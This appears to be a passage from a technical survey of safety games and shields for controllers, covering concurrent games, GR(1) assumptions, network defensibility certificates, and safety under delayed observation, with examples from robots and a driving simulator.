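Kiefer and colleagues prove that the side that wants to avoid a state always has an optimal strategy that needs no memory, provided it has finitely many actions in each state. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2012) note in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* that both sides generally need to randomise, and that the best probabilities each can secure add up to 1. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Chatterjee (2008) report in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* that the agent's optimal probabilities can be irrational, so a program may only be able to approximate them. The side that wants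 to reach a state has an optimal strategy from only some states, and Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021) give a procedure for finding those states in *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games*.

An optimal strategy may still guarantee nothing. In the runner's game, the best probability of safety that the agent can guarantee is 0, so every strategy it has is optimal. The agent can still keep the runner's probability of getting home below 1, whatever the runner does, by secretly tossing a coin before the game. On heads it never throws, and on tails it throws with probability one half in each round. This strategy does not guarantee that the probability stays below 1 by any fixed amount.

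A probability near 1 also doesn't mean the danger is close. In *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen chain seven such games together. Dante wants to climb seven terraces to Paradise. Every day Lucifer hides a penny, and Dante guesses which side is up. If he is right, he climbs one terrace. If he wrongly guesses heads, he returns to the first terrace, and if he wrongly guesses tails, he loses forever.

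Dante can reach Paradise with a probability as close to 1 as he likes, but any strategy that guarantees him a probability of at least 3/4 allows Lucifer to delay him for roughly $10^{25}$ years. Guessing tails corresponds to running, so he can only rarely risk it. If his strategy depends only on which terrace he is on, he must guess tails on the first terrace with a probability below one in $10^{34}$. If Paradise is the unsafe state, an agent in Lucifer's position cannot guarantee any safety in the long run, but it can stay safe for longer than any machine will last.

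A simple, cautious way to handle simultaneous moves is to compute the winning region as if the environment saw each action before responding. A shield for that game remains correct when the environment has to choose without seeing the action, because the environment then has less information. The drawback is that this method counts states like the one behind the two windows as lost, because no action there is certain to be safe, even though a coin toss halves the risk.

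### What to do when an assumption fails

Engineers often write down assumptions that limit what the environment may do. The winning region may be empty if they let the environment do too much, but if they rule out too much, the guarantee they get can fail in use.

Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, give the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that must visit every room in a flat again and again. It can't do so if the doors stay shut, so the engineers assume that every door opens again and again. Requirements of this form are known as *generalised reactivity (1)*, or GR(1):

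$$\Box\Diamond A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \Box\Diamond A_m \implies \Box\Diamond G_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \Box\Diamond G_n.$$

The symbols $\Box\Diamond$ mean "infinitely often". Each $A_i$ is an assumption, here that door $i$ is open, and each $G_j$ is a guarantee, here that the robot is in room $j$. If every assumption holds infinitely often, every guarantee must too.

Krishna and colleagues identify three problems with the usual way of solving such games. First, an adversary can open each door while the robot is far away and shut it whenever the robot approaches. The assumptions hold because every door opens infinitely often, but the robot never gets through. Second, the robot satisfies the formula automatically if even one door stays locked forever, so it could stop cleaning the rooms it can still reach. Third, and worse, the robot can keep a door locked by parking where it prevents the door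 from opening.

They call a strategy *graceful* if it wins and always leaves the environment a way to fulfil every assumption, which rules out the parking trick. Earlier work had also found strategies that keep as many guarantees as possible when assumptions fail. Combining the two directly takes doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees, so Krishna and colleagues assume a less hostile environment. As long as the robot's strategy is graceful, it must not affect which doors keep opening. For each strategy, the time between successive openings of such a door must also have a limit, though the robot needn't know it.

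Before the robot starts, a program computes a library of graceful strategies, one for each set of doors that might keep opening. Each strategy visits as many rooms as possible if only the doors in its set keep opening. While the robot runs, a monitor for each door keeps a score between 0 and 1. The score returns to 1 whenever the door is open and otherwise shrinks by a percentage at each step. That percentage falls each time the door is seen open, so the score drops more slowly for a door that has often been open. With the settings from the experiments, a step when the door isn't open lowers the score by 45% if the door has been seen open once, but by only about 6% if it has been seen open twenty times.

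The robot turns these scores into probabilities for the different sets of doors and uses them to pick a strategy from the library at random. Krishna and colleagues prove that it almost surely settles on the best strategy for the doors that actually keep opening. This guarantee does not rule out early mistakes, so if the robot makes an irreversible choice before it has learned enough, "best" means the best that is still possible.

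Tests of the method covered 12 small problems with two or three assumptions each and at most 54 states. In simulations, the robot took between 72 and 274 steps on average to become 99% committed to the right strategy. The simulated environments behaved arbitrarily for a while and then consistently fulfilled a fixed set of assumptions, as the proof requires. The tests therefore don't show what happens against an environment that keeps changing in response to the agent.

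The robot can learn from a broken assumption because it can clean a missed room tomorrow, but a safety violation can't be undone. If engineers assume that the wind never blows the agent into a4 after R in a3, their shield allows R there. The first time that assumption fails, the agent lands in a4 and is doomed. For a safety rule, it is therefore much better to rely on a fence than on the wind's past behavior.

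### Certifying that a system can be defended

Hsain and Almuhammadi use safety games to compare designs before anyone builds them. Their method takes a model of the system, a defender's rule for what must never happen, and a separate attacker's rule for what the attacker may do. The system is *defensible* if its initial state is in the winning region. The *defensibility certificate* either gives the defender a strategy that wins against every permitted attack or proves that no such strategy exists. Testing can't provide that proof, because a defender that keeps losing might just have learned badly.

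The computation has to use the defender's rule to mark states as unsafe and the attacker's rule to delete moves. If it instead marked a state as unsafe when the attacker had broken its own rule, the attacker could always win by breaking that rule. In their example, every state would end up in the attractor.

The example is a network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The attacker starts in the gateway and can spread along six links or destroy machines it has entered, but it may use its Destroy action at most twice. The defender can inspect, isolate, reconnect and repair machines. The defender's rule is that the database and the backup server must never both be compromised or destroyed, and at least three machines must stay in operation. The game has 150,000 states, of which 100,000 break this rule and 23,730 form the winning region.

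Hsain and Almuhammadi then changed one thing at a time. For each version, they also trained an attacker and a defender against each other inside the winning region and measured the average share of machines that stayed clean:

| Version | States in the winning region | Defender's actions the shield allows | Clean machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 23,730 | 72% | 53.9% |
| Many more links | 23,310 | 71% | 22.7% |
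| Unlimited Destroy actions | 20,526 | 46% | 47.5% |
| Only two machines must stay in operation | 33,966 | 82% | 77.9% |
| One link fewer | 23,858 | 73% | 80.7% |

The defender can prevent the forbidden outcomes in all five versions, but it kept 80.7% of the machines clean in one and only 22.7% in another. The winning regions of these two versions differ by just 548 states. The extra links let the attacker spread faster, but the defender can still win by giving up most of the network.

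Forced distance also shows that the link removed in the last version, which runs directly from the gateway to the workstation, matters only for longer attacks. Removing it did not change the number of states from which the attacker can force a violation in one or two moves, but it reduced the number that need three moves from 256 to 224 and the number that need four from 384 to 288.

With unlimited destruction, the defender lost over a third of its permitted actions but relatively few clean machines, because the attacker can't destroy a clean machine without entering it first. Unlimited destruction seemed to help the defender early in training. The unlimited attacker wasted many of its exploratory moves on Destroy and did more damage than the limited one only after about 1,770 of the 3,000 training episodes. A short test against a learning attacker could therefore have suggested that the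 more powerful attacker was less dangerous. Giving the attacker extra moves never enlarges the defender's winning region, so that measure can't mislead in this way.

The clean-machine figures come from one learning method and don't bound what a better attacker could do. The certificate applies to a defender who sees the complete state, including intrusions that are labeled unnoticed in the model. Hsain and Almuhammadi also tried 90 random networks, and all of them were defensible, so the yes-or-no verdict didn't distinguish between any of the designs they tried.

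### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Krishna and colleagues argue that an adversary is often just a stand-in for unknown behaviour. Doors, for example, don't respond to a robot's movements by closing to block it. If a computation finds no winning strategy only because it allows them to, its result applies to an environment that the robot will never encounter.

This is a good reason to remove moves that can't happen, but a weaker reason to give up worst-case analysis. A computation that finds no safe state can show which move is responsible. In the last row of the cliff table, no state is safe, but a1 becomes safe again if the wind can't move the agent to a2 after action L in a1. An engineer might be able to prevent that move by building a wall. If the move is possible but rare, a model with probabilities suits it better.

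Engineers can check how much a guarantee depends on a doubtful assumption by running the computation again without it. The original network is still defensible when the attacker may destroy as often as it likes, so someone who doesn't trust the limit of two can install the stricter shield and still have a guarantee. The stricter shield leaves the defender fewer actions, which seems reasonable if losing both the database and the backup would be permanent. If failure only means that a robot misses a room, it would make more sense to start with the hopeful assumption and adapt.

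A worst-case analysis can also make a system look safer than it is. The defender never broke its rule, but only 22.7% of the machines were clean, and an operator would hardly call that network safe. Modeling a more hostile environment wouldn't have revealed this, because the rule doesn't mention clean machines. An engineer who cares how many machines are clean has to add that to the rule or measure it separately.

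## What happens when the agent sees the world late?

So far, the agent has always known its current state when choosing an action. Real agents usually have some delay. A car's computer takes time to find a pedestrian in a camera image, a network takes time to carry a message, and a motor takes time to speed up. The pedestrian may take another step before the car brakes, so an action that was safe in the state the car observed may be unsafe by the time it takes effect.

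Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020) introduced *games under delayed control* in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*. The game graph is the same as in a game without delay, but the agent sees each state $\delta$ rounds late. Each action takes effect in the current state, but when the agent chooses it, the latest state the agent has seen is $\delta$ rounds old. The agent knows the initial state, but it has to choose its first $\delta+1$ actions before it sees any of the environment's moves.

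A strategy that works for one delay can be adapted to any shorter delay, because the agent can ignore the newer information. If the delay varies, engineers can therefore plan for the longest one they expect.

### Why the agent must remember its own actions

The agent sees the environment's moves late, but it knows its own actions immediately. An action is *pending* if the agent hasn't yet seen the state it led to. With a delay of one round there is always one pending action after the start. On the cliff, the agent can then work out the following:

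| Last state seen | Pending action | Where the agent may be now | Safe actions now |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | L | a1 | L, R |
| a1 | R | a2 | L, R |
| a2 | L | a1 or a3 | L |
| a2 | R | a3 | L |
| a3 | L | a2 | L, R |

There is no row for a3 with R pending, because an agent that follows the table never plays R there. The table allows R when the agent last saw itself in a3, next to the edge, because the agent has since stepped back to a2. An agent that last saw itself in a2 may since have moved to a3, so the table doesn't allow R in that case.

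With a delay of two rounds, the agent must also remember the order of its actions. Suppose it last saw a1. If it has since played L and then R, it is in a2 and can safely play either action. If it played R and then L, it may be in a3, where only L is safe.

Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay*, give an example in which the last state seen isn't enough to stay safe. They count single moves, so their delay of 2 is one round here. The agent starts in c1 and has two actions, *a* and *b*:

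| Agent's state | Where play can go after *a* | Where play can go after *b* |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | c2 | c3 |
| c2 | c1 or c3 | unsafe |
| c3 | unsafe | c1 or c2 |

The agent must play *a* in c2 and *b* in c3, while both actions are safe in c1. With a delay of one round, an agent that last saw c2 is now in c1 or c3, so it should play *b*, which is safe in both. Similarly, it should play *a* if it last saw c3.

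If the agent last saw c1, it could now be in c2 or c3, and no action is safe in both. But it can tell which state it is in from the action it chose in c1, because *a* leads only to c2 and *b* only to c3. It therefore has to repeat that action. If the agent hasn't stored the action, it can work out what it played from the state before c1. For example, if play came to c1 from c2, then c2 was the last state the agent had seen when it chose its action in c1, so it must have played *b*.

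### Turning a delay into a larger game

Adding a queue of pending actions to each state turns a delayed game into an ordinary one. A state of the new game consists of the last state the agent has seen and the agent's $\delta$ pending actions in order. In each round, the agent adds an action to the back of the queue, the action at the front takes effect, and the environment responds. The agent can see the whole state of the new game, so the attractor computation finds the states from which the agent can stay safe.

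The queue also shows why seeing late and acting late are the same problem. An agent that sees perfectly but whose motors respond $\delta$ rounds late also has to choose actions for a state it can't see yet. In *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, Larsen and Zimmermann (2025) credit this argument to Fränzle and his co-authors and use the late-acting version.

The disadvantage of this reduction is that it multiplies the number of states. If the agent has $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and the delay is $\delta$ rounds, each original state needs $|\mathcal{A}|^\delta$ copies, one for every possible queue. The agent on the cliff has two actions, so a delay of ten rounds requires 1,024 copies of each state. The robot that collects treasures while avoiding a child has 25 actions, so even a delay of three rounds requires 15,625 copies.

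### Adding one round of delay at a time

Chen and colleagues also developed an algorithm that avoids building the whole queue game at once. It first solves the game without delay and then increases the delay by one round at a time. Let $\xi_d(s, [y_1, \dots, y_d])$ be the set of actions that are safe with a delay of $d$ rounds when the agent last saw $s$ and its pending actions are $y_1$ to $y_d$, with the oldest first. The algorithm starts with

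$$\xi_d(s, [y_1, \dots, y_d]) = \bigcap_{s'} \xi_{d-1}(s', [y_2, \dots, y_d]),$$

where $s'$ runs over the states to which play can move after $y_1$ in $s$. These are the states that the agent could see next. Once it sees one of them, $y_1$ is no longer pending, and the rest of the problem has a delay of only $d-1$ rounds. The agent has to choose before it knows which state it will see, so the action must be safe for all of them.

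For example, suppose the walker on the cliff last saw a2 and has two pending L's. The older L leads to a1 or a3. According to the table for a delay of one round, L and R are both safe after either state with L pending, so both are safe now, even though the walker doesn't know whether it is in a1 or a2.

The intersection may include an action that is safe now but leaves no safe action later, so the algorithm has to remove such actions. This happens in the game of Fränzle and colleagues when the delay is two rounds. If the agent last saw c1 and has two pending *a*'s, it is now in c1 or c3, so the formula allows *b*. But the agent will next see c2, with *a* and *b* pending, and by then it could be in any of the three states. No action is safe in both c2 and c3, so the algorithm deletes *b*. After all such deletions nothing remains, so the agent can't guarantee safety with this delay.

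The algorithm saves time by considering short delays first and deleting the states from which the agent can't stay safe. If the agent can't stay safe from a state with a delay of one round, it can't with a delay of two either. Fränzle and colleagues report that even a simple implementation by Chen and colleagues was faster than solving the full queue game with the best available software. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially with the delay.

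Cano Córdoba extends the algorithm to agents that remember only their last $\mu$ actions. The running time is then at most proportional to

$$\delta \cdot |S_{\text{ag}}| \cdot |\mathcal{A}_{\text{env}}| \cdot |\mathcal{A}|^{\mu},$$

where $|S_{\text{ag}}|$ is the number of agent states and $|\mathcal{A}_{\text{env}}|$ is the largest number of moves the environment can choose from. A smaller memory makes the computation cheaper, but the agent may have fewer safe actions. If it has forgotten its oldest pending action, the algorithm considers every action it could have taken.

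This can be too cautious. On the cliff with a delay of one round and no memory, the algorithm allows no action when the agent last saw a3, because the forgotten action could have been R. Yet an agent that always plays L stays safe without memory. If any strategy can keep the agent safe under a delay of $\delta$ rounds, then one that remembers the last $\delta$ actions can too.

### The controllability value

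The *controllability value* of a state is the longest delay under which the agent can still keep that state safe. More exactly, it is the largest $\delta$ for which at least one queue of pending actions leaves the agent a safe action after it sees the state. States outside the winning region get the value −1, because the agent can't keep them safe even without delay.

Requiring only one suitable queue is enough, even though the agent might see the state with a different one. An agent that follows the computed strategy never gets into a combination of state and queue that has no safe action.

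In the game of Fränzle and colleagues, c1, c2 and c3 all have a controllability value of 1. On the cliff, a1, a2 and a3 have no finite limit, because the agent can always play L without looking. A long delay still restricts what else the agent can do, because to walk towards the edge without falling off, it has to know where the edge is.

Cano Córdoba gives another example, in which a robot moves on a 7-by-9 grid with two forbidden fields. In each round, the robot can move one field, and the environment can then push it one field in any direction. With a delay of one or two rounds, the robot can be guaranteed to avoid the forbidden fields if it starts on any other field, but with a delay of three rounds, this is no longer true for four starting fields near the forbidden ones.

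A shield can use the controllability value, as it can the robustness value, to choose a replacement for an unsafe action. Because the current state is unknown, the shield averages this value over all the states that each safe replacement could lead to and picks the replacement with the highest average.

Computing controllability requires solving the game for each delay in turn, so engineers have to set an upper limit on the delay. With a limit of three rounds, a state that tolerates exactly three rounds of delay gets the same value as one that tolerates a hundred.

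### Can the agent tolerate any delay?

An agent that tolerates a delay of 100 rounds might still fail at 101. Chen and colleagues conjectured that every safety game has a threshold delay, at most exponential in the size of the game, and that an agent that can stay safe under this delay can stay safe under every delay. Fränzle and colleagues proved the conjecture.

A short argument shows why such a delay exists. Under a long delay, the agent must choose many actions at the start without seeing any of the environment's moves, and these actions must be safe whatever the environment does. After each action, the agent might be in any of a set of states. A game with $n$ agent states has only $2^n - 1$ such sets, so if the delay is at least $2^n$ rounds, one set must occur twice. The agent can then repeat the actions between the two occurrences forever, staying safe under any delay because it doesn't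 need to see the environment's moves.

Fränzle and colleagues also show that the exponential bound can't be improved much in general. In some games, the agent can stay safe under an exponentially long delay but can't under some longer delay.

They prove that deciding whether the agent can tolerate every delay is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the game. It probably takes exponential time in the worst case, whereas the same question without delay takes linear time.

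Less is known about whether the agent can tolerate one particular delay, such as 1,000 rounds. Fränzle and colleagues show that deciding this is at least as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial space. The obvious method, building the queue game, can take doubly exponential time, because a delay written with $n$ binary digits can be almost $2^n$ rounds long and the number of queues grows exponentially with the delay. The researchers leave open whether a much faster method exists.

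Their proofs use the *delay game*, which Frederick Hosch and Lawrence Landweber described in 1972. In this game, one player has to announce its moves several rounds in advance. An agent that sees late is in a similar position, because it has to choose its actions before it sees what it is responding to. Fränzle and colleagues prove that the agent can guarantee a win under delay exactly when the announcing player can win the corresponding delay game, so known results about delay games also apply to agents that see late.

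### Games that neither side can win

An agent that can't guarantee safety under delay may still stay safe. Fränzle and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent and the environment take turns naming heads or tails, starting with the agent. The agent loses if its second call matches the environment's first.

Without a delay, the agent hears the environment's call and names the other side. With a delay of one round or more, it has to choose its second call before it hears the environment's first. Whichever side it chooses, the environment might name the same one, so no deterministic strategy guarantees the agent's safety. But the environment can't guarantee a win either, because it has to guess a call the agent hasn't made yet.

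This can't happen in an ordinary game where the sides take turns, because one side can always force a win. The queue game is an ordinary game, and here the environment wins it by reading the agent's next call from the queue. The environment can't see the queue in the original game, so the queue game gives it too much information. The extra information doesn't affect whether the agent can *guarantee* safety, because the environment could do the same damage by guessing correctly.

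The agent can improve its chances by choosing at random. If it tosses a coin for its second call, it stays safe with probability one half, whatever the environment does. Neither side can guarantee a better result.

Fränzle and colleagues show that the agent's best probability of winning can be any fraction between 0 and 1 if the environment also sees late. For example, suppose the agent picks a digit from 0 to 9, the environment then picks one too, and the agent wins if the last digit of their sum is at most 6. An environment that sees the agent's digit can always make the sum end in 9. If it doesn't see the digit in time, the agent can make every last digit equally likely by picking at random, so it wins with probability 0.7.

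Randomising helps an agent more when it wants to reach something than when it wants to avoid something. If the agent plays the coin game repeatedly and needs the environment to guess wrong only once, tossing a coin succeeds with probability 1. If a single correct guess causes an accident, the agent has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten independent games. A shield that guarantees safety must treat both versions of the coin game as lost when the agent sees late.

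### Delays measured in seconds

Dividing time into rounds can leave out timing details that matter to a machine. Larsen and Zimmermann therefore study delays in *timed games*, where clocks run continuously and an action can happen at any moment. In their version, the agent schedules an action, and it takes effect after a fixed delay.

The example is a conveyor belt made of Lego. A box waits at the start of the belt, then passes a drill and a paint station before it reaches a piston. The environment decides how long the box spends in each place, between 8 and 10 seconds. The agent has to kick the box off the belt while it is at the piston, but a kick takes effect only 13 or 22 seconds after the agent orders it.

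The agent can succeed by ordering the 22-second kick as soon as the box reaches the drill. The box reaches the piston within 20 seconds and stays there until at least 24 seconds have passed, so it is certain to be there after 22 seconds.

Larsen and Zimmermann show that no strategy is certain to work if the box can spend as little as 6 seconds in each place. The box might reach the piston as late as 20 seconds after reaching the drill, or leave the piston as early as 18 seconds after, so any kick timed from the drill could miss. Waiting until the box reaches the paint station isn't certain to work either, because the box is sure to be at the piston only between 10 and 12 seconds later, and the shorter kick takes 13. The delay hasn't changed, but the environment's extra freedom over timing makes it too long.

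If the number of pending actions has no limit, no algorithm can decide for every timed game whether the agent can succeed. This holds for both safety and reaching a goal, even without an opponent. The agent can schedule any number of actions within one second, so it can use the queue as unlimited memory. Larsen and Zimmermann represent the counters of a simple computer by the numbers of pending actions of two kinds. An algorithm for these games could then decide whether any given computer of this kind ever stops, which is impossible.

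The problem becomes solvable if the number of pending actions is limited. Larsen and Zimmermann convert the delayed game into an ordinary timed game, which existing tools such as UPPAAL can solve. The method takes doubly exponential time. A limit seems reasonable for real machines, since a controller can send only a limited number of commands per second. In games divided into rounds, a fixed delay already limits the number of pending actions, because the agent takes one action per round.

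### How much does a delay cost the agent?

Cano Córdoba tested shields that allow for delay in the grid where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The child moves one field per round, and the robot can move up to three. As before, the results are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps. The table gives the number of treasures collected, followed by the number of times the shield intervened:

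| Delay in rounds | Pre-shield | Post-shield that maximises robustness | Post-shield that maximises controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.1 / 117.4 | 42.5 / 90.9 | 41.3 / 85.0 |
| 1 | 36.0 / 150.4 | 34.3 / 107.5 | 33.9 / 95.9 |
| 2 | 34.6 / 160.1 | 31.5 / 114.1 | 31.8 / 106.9 |
| 3 | 30.2 / 182.2 | 26.8 / 122.0 | 27.5 / 122.7 |

With the pre-shield, a delay of three rounds reduced the number of treasures collected by 40% and increased interventions by 55%. The first round of delay accounted for 14 of the lost treasures, and the next two rounds together accounted for 6. The delay makes the child's current position less certain, so the shield keeps the robot further from where the child was last seen. The robot then can't reach some treasures that would have been safe to collect.

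The pre-shield let the robot collect the most treasures at every delay, but it also intervened most often. The two post-shields chose the same replacement in most states, so their results were similar. The post-shield that maximised controllability intervened less often than the other at delays of up to two rounds, but not at three. This may be because the experiments capped the controllability value at three. At that delay, every state that the shield lets the robot enter already has this value, so it can't help choose between them.

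Cano Córdoba and colleagues point out that shields that maximise robustness intervened almost as rarely and took less computation. These results come from one grid with a child that moves partly at random. They show how much the guarantee interferes with the agent in ordinary play, but they don't test it against the most dangerous child the model allows.

### Delayed shields in a driving simulator

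The second set of experiments used CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. Cano Córdoba and colleagues made its standard driving program more reckless, then added a shield. In one test the car approached a crossing at the same time as another car, and in the other it approached pedestrians at a crosswalk. Each round lasted half a second, so the longest delay, three rounds, was 1.5 seconds.

In the pedestrian model, a person can walk one metre in any direction per round. With a delay of three rounds, a pedestrian could be up to three metres from where the car last saw them. The shield has to keep the car at or below 2 metres per second when it is within 5 metres of a pedestrian who is closer to the crosswalk than the car is.

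Longer delays made the shields brake earlier. Without a delay, the shield at the crossing braked continuously until the danger had passed. With a delay, it often braked and released several times during one approach. It braked because the other car might have sped up, then released when a late observation showed that it hadn't.

No shielded car broke the safety rule in any of the tests, even when rounding errors left the shield without a safe action to offer.

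The time needed to compute a shield grew quickly with the delay:

| Delay | Crossing | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 0.5 seconds | 13 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 second | 48 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 167 seconds | 119 seconds |

These times are manageable because engineers compute the shield before the car starts driving. After the first round of delay, each further round multiplied the computation time by about 3.5. This is close to the expected factor of three, since the car has three actions (accelerate, brake and coast) and each extra round therefore triples the number of queues.

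Cano Córdoba suggests that a finer model would make the rounding errors negligible. But if the finer model also uses shorter rounds, the same delay spans more of them. With rounds of a quarter of a second, a delay of 1.5 seconds would be six rounds instead of three. If computing time kept growing at the same rate, the shield for the crossing would take about two hours to compute instead of three minutes, and the extra distances and speeds in the finer model would add to that.

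## Does distance from danger protect an agent that sees late?

Cano Córdoba proves that a large distance from danger doesn't guarantee a high tolerance for delay. A state can be arbitrarily far from danger and still not tolerate a given delay, and a state right next to danger can tolerate any delay. Such a guarantee would have been convenient, because robustness values take much less computation than controllability values. Even so, in the treasure grid, a shield that kept the robot far from danger coped with delay about as well as one that steered it towards states with a high tolerance for delay.

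### Far from danger but defeated by one round of delay

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of 100 states, k1 to k100. Every action moves it one state forward, and the environment has no choice until the agent has acted in k100. The environment then puts the agent in either a left room or a right room. The agent must play L in the left room and R in the right room. The wrong action leads directly to an unsafe state, and the correct one makes the agent safe forever.

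An agent that sees without delay knows which room it is in, so every state here except the unsafe one is in the winning region. The robustness value of k1 is 101, because it takes 99 rounds to reach k100, one more to enter a room and one more to play the wrong action.

With a delay of one round, the agent has to act in the room when the last state it has seen is k100. If it plays L, the environment may have chosen the right room, and if it plays R, the environment may have chosen the left one, so no deterministic strategy guarantees survival. Every state in the corridor has a controllability value of 0. A longer corridor would raise the robustness value of k1 but leave the controllability values at 0.

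At the end of the long corridor, the agent is in the same position as in the heads-or-tails game of Fränzle and colleagues. As in that game, tossing a coin saves it half the time, whatever the environment does. A longer corridor delays the risk without changing its size.

If the agent also has a third action in each room, which is to wait there safely, it can tolerate any delay, because it can wait until it has seen which room it is in and then play the correct action. The robustness value of k1 is still 101, because the wrong action is still available. The distance is therefore the same in both versions, even though the agent could tolerate no delay in the first.

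### Failing at a chosen delay

Cano Córdoba's theorem covers every delay $\delta \geq 1$ and every $k \geq 0$. For each pair, there is a game with a state $s$ that the agent can't keep safe under a delay of $\delta$ rounds, even though

$$\rho(s) \geq \delta + k + 1,$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the robustness value. A corridor of $\delta + k$ states already proves this. The proof in the thesis uses a more elaborate game, in which the agent can handle shorter delays and fails only when the delay reaches $\delta$.

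In the game for a delay of three rounds, the agent takes its first action, and the environment then puts it on one of two parallel tracks. The agent spends two rounds on the tracks, where action *x* keeps it on its current track and action *y* switches it to the other. At the end, the action that is safe on one track is fatal on the other.

The agent knows how many times it has switched tracks, but this tells it where it is only if it knows where it started. With a delay of two rounds, it has seen its first track by the time it reaches the end and can work out where it is, but with a delay of three rounds it hasn't yet seen that track, so it can't. The same result holds for longer delays if the tracks are longer.

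The starting state of this game has a robustness value of 4. To increase the distance further, Cano Córdoba makes fatal actions lead to a guessing area instead of an unsafe state. In this area, the environment picks a new state every round, and each state has a different fatal action. An agent that sees without delay can stay there forever by avoiding each round's fatal action, so the area belongs to the winning region and adds one round to the distance. An agent that sees late could make a fatal guess in its first round there. Repeating the construction adds as many rounds as desired.

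The robustness value fails here because it measures the distance to the edge of the winning region in the game without delay. An agent that sees late can lose its guarantee of safety long before it reaches that edge. A corridor at the start would have been a simpler way to add the same distance, but the guessing areas also show why the value fails.

We could instead measure the distance to the edge of the winning region in the queue game. With a delay of one round, k1 would then get the value 0. But the queue game is so large that this measure would take a lot of computation.

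### Close to danger but unaffected by delay

For the opposite case, imagine a bridge made of planks. On each plank, either L or R takes the walker to the next plank and the other action takes it over the side. The correct sequence is fixed, and the walker knows it. Every plank has a robustness value of 1, since a single wrong step is fatal.

The walker can still cross under a delay of 1,000 rounds. It knows the last plank it saw and every step it has taken since, so it can work out which plank it is on. A delay hides only the environment's recent moves, and the environment never has a choice here. Cano Córdoba uses games of this kind to prove that for every $\delta \geq 1$ and $k \geq 1$, some state has a robustness value of at most $\delta$ and a controllability value of at least $\delta + k$.

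The environment does have choices on the windy cliff, but a3 also has both a robustness value of 1 and unlimited tolerance for delay, because a walker that keeps playing L doesn't need to know where it is.

An agent can therefore cope with delay if it can work out where it is, or if it has an action that is safe everywhere it might be and leaves it with another such action next round. Neither condition depends on how many rounds away the danger is.

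### When the agent forgets its own actions

Another of Cano Córdoba's theorems does connect distance and delay. It concerns agents that remember only the last $\mu$ of their $\delta$ pending actions. If such an agent can keep a state $s$ safe, the theorem states that

$$\rho(s) \geq \delta - \mu + 1.$$

For the proof, suppose that the robustness value is smaller, so that some path leaves the winning region within $\delta - \mu$ rounds. When $s is the last state the agent has seen, it has forgotten its first $\delta - \mu$ actions since then. Those actions and the environment's moves might have followed this path. The agent would then have already left the winning region, and no action could guarantee its safety.

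For example, with a delay of five rounds and a memory of two actions, the state would have to be at least four rounds from the edge of the winning region. If the agent remembers all its pending actions, the bound is only one round, which every state in the winning region satisfies, so the theorem is consistent with the bridge.

Cano Córdoba concludes that an agent needs more memory as the delay grows, and that no memoryless strategy works once the delay is long enough. On the cliff, a1 has a robustness value of 3, so an agent that starts there would have to remember at least eight actions to stay safe under a delay of ten rounds. But an agent that always plays L stays safe under any delay without remembering any actions.

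The proof assumes that the forgotten actions could have been anything, so it fails for this agent. On the cliff, every path out of the winning region includes playing R in a3. An agent that always plays L knows that it hasn't played R, even if it doesn't remember its individual actions.

The thesis uses two definitions that give different results here. It defines a strategy as winning if every play *that follows the strategy* is safe, so "always L" is winning. But it defines a state as controllable if the strategy its algorithm computes allows some action there, and that algorithm accounts for every action the agent could have forgotten, including ones the agent would never take. The bound is correct for the algorithm's results but not for every agent with limited memory.

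Playing L forever is also not the only way around the bound. With a delay of one round, the walker can use a rule that depends only on the last state it saw:

- After seeing a1 or a3, it may play L or R.
- After seeing a2, it must play L.

The walker can enter a3 only from a2, so whenever it is in a3, the last state it has seen is a2 and it plays L. This rule allows exactly as much as the best rule for a walker that remembers its pending action. Fränzle and colleagues note in a footnote that players can always reconstruct their own earlier moves, as the agent did in their game with the states c1 to c3.

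The algorithm's caution does avoid a difficulty, which is that an agent with limited memory may have no maximally permissive strategy. Suppose the agent must choose A or B in the first round and repeat its choice in the second, with a delay of one round and no memory. Always choosing A is safe, and so is always choosing B, but a strategy that allowed both actions would also allow A followed by B, which is fatal. A designer would have to pick one of the two safe rules. The algorithm rejects both because it finds no second action that is safe after both possible first choices.

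The bound does hold for an agent that can't rule out any of the actions it has forgotten. For example, when a drone's main controller fails, a backup controller may take over without a record of the commands still on their way to the motors. The backup doesn't know what rule the main controller was following, so it has to allow for every possible command.

On the cliff, if such a backup last saw the walker in a1 and two unknown commands are pending, the walker must now be in a1, a2 or a3, so the backup can keep it safe by playing L from then on. With three pending, the walker might already be in a4. If the backup last saw the walker in a3, even one unknown command could have been fatal. Distance is necessary for this kind of controller, but it isn't always sufficient. In the corridor, k1 satisfies the bound for every delay up to 100 rounds, but a one-round delay is enough to defeat the agent.

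### Choosing a replacement by its average

Cano Córdoba's post-shields pick the safe replacement with the highest average robustness or controllability value. In symbols, the average for a replacement $y$ is

$$E(y) = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{s' \in F} \varphi(s'),$$

where $\varphi$ is the chosen measure. $F$ lists the states that could result once the pending actions and $y$ have all taken effect. It includes a state once for every sequence of environment moves that leads there.

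Ranking replacements by their average value can favour one with a worse possible outcome. A replacement that leads to states with values 1 and 9 ranks above one that leads to two states with value 4, although a hostile environment would choose the state with value 1. Cano Córdoba suggests using realistic probabilities for the environment's moves where available, but leaves this to future work.

The thesis illustrates the method on its 7-by-9 grid, where the two forbidden fields are (4, 4) and (6, 7). The robot may also stand still, the environment may also do nothing, and a move off the grid has no effect.

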